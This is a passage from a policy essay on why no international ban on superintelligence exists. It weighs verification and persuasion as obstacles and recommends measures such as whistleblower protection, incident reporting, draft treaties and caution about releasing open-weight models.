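Progress on the right obstacle doubles the chance of a ban, while the same progress on the wrong one adds one percentage point. In practice the effects would overlap, because leaders who fear advanced AI accept more inspection, and good inspections make a ban more credible.

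Someone who wrongly blames structural obstacles for the lack of a ban may never ask leaders for one, which makes a ban less likely. The forum post *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter-productive* complains that people who call AI treaties impossible settle for weak substitutes, even though the EU, China, Japan and South Korea have all passed laws on AI. National laws are much easier to pass than a treaty between rivals, but the complaint about giving up too early is fair.

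People who wrongly think persuasion is the main obstacle to a ban may win over leaders, only to find that those leaders can't verify each other's compliance. If the leaders sign anyway, the more honest side stops and the other may not. If they wait for verification equipment, engineers may need years to develop it. A single shock can change a government's mind much faster, as Mythos did in Washington within weeks. Even people who think persuasion is the main obstacle therefore have reason to start working on verification now.

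### Where the diagnosis does not settle the course

Someone who attributes the lack of a ban to structural obstacles may still want one soon, because delay makes monitoring harder. Miotti fears that ASI could eventually require so few resources that terrorists could build it. If states already struggle to agree, they will struggle more when an agreement has to include more states and cover smaller sites that are harder to inspect.

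But a treaty signed early has to survive these changes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any attempt to restrict who has powerful AI to erode constantly. The argument for hurrying therefore works only if the ban slows the changes down. A ban that stops large training runs but lets research and chip production continue would benefit much less from starting early.

Conversely, someone who thinks the obstacle is that too few people are persuaded may prefer small steps because they can help persuade more. According to Reason, Casar, who co-sponsored the full ban on superintelligence, said in November 2026 that he also wanted a "skinny bill" against AI systems that improve themselves, which he thought might win some Republican votes. A narrow law would make companies explain to Congress how much of their research AI already does, and the answer might alarm some members more than any briefing.

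Small steps can also reassure people who ought to be worried. A politician who has voted for a narrow bill can tell voters that the problem is solved. Whether a step persuades or reassures people probably depends on what it reveals. A rule that requires companies to publish how much AI is speeding up their research can change minds, while a promise to behave responsibly gives people no new information.

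### What is worth doing either way

Protection for whistleblowers is useful under both explanations. An employee who reports a dangerous result may convince a minister, and one who reports a secret project may expose a violation that no sensor would detect. Compulsory incident reports would also give leaders evidence and accustom companies to disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor support both measures, along with early-warning systems and more technical experts in government, because they would help whether or not ASI is near. Campaigners could accept all of these and still pursue a ban.

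A complete draft treaty is cheap to keep ready, and updating its thresholds every year would keep governments from having to start with outdated numbers. Joint tests of inspection equipment cost more, but they would show sceptical officials what they could verify and how much secret information they would reveal.

Stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would save lives even if nobody ever built ASI. RAND researchers say that a country which manages AI's risks well could overtake one that took an early lead and then suffered serious failures. If leaders believed this, they would have less to fear from coming second, and restraint would be easier.

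The two sides want incompatible policies on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage their release so that defenders everywhere can use them and no single company becomes too powerful. They acknowledge that such releases might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they would change this policy if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they expect. By Collingridge's test, delaying the release of the most capable models while the dispute continues would be safer, because a company can still publish a model later but cannot take it back once it is published.
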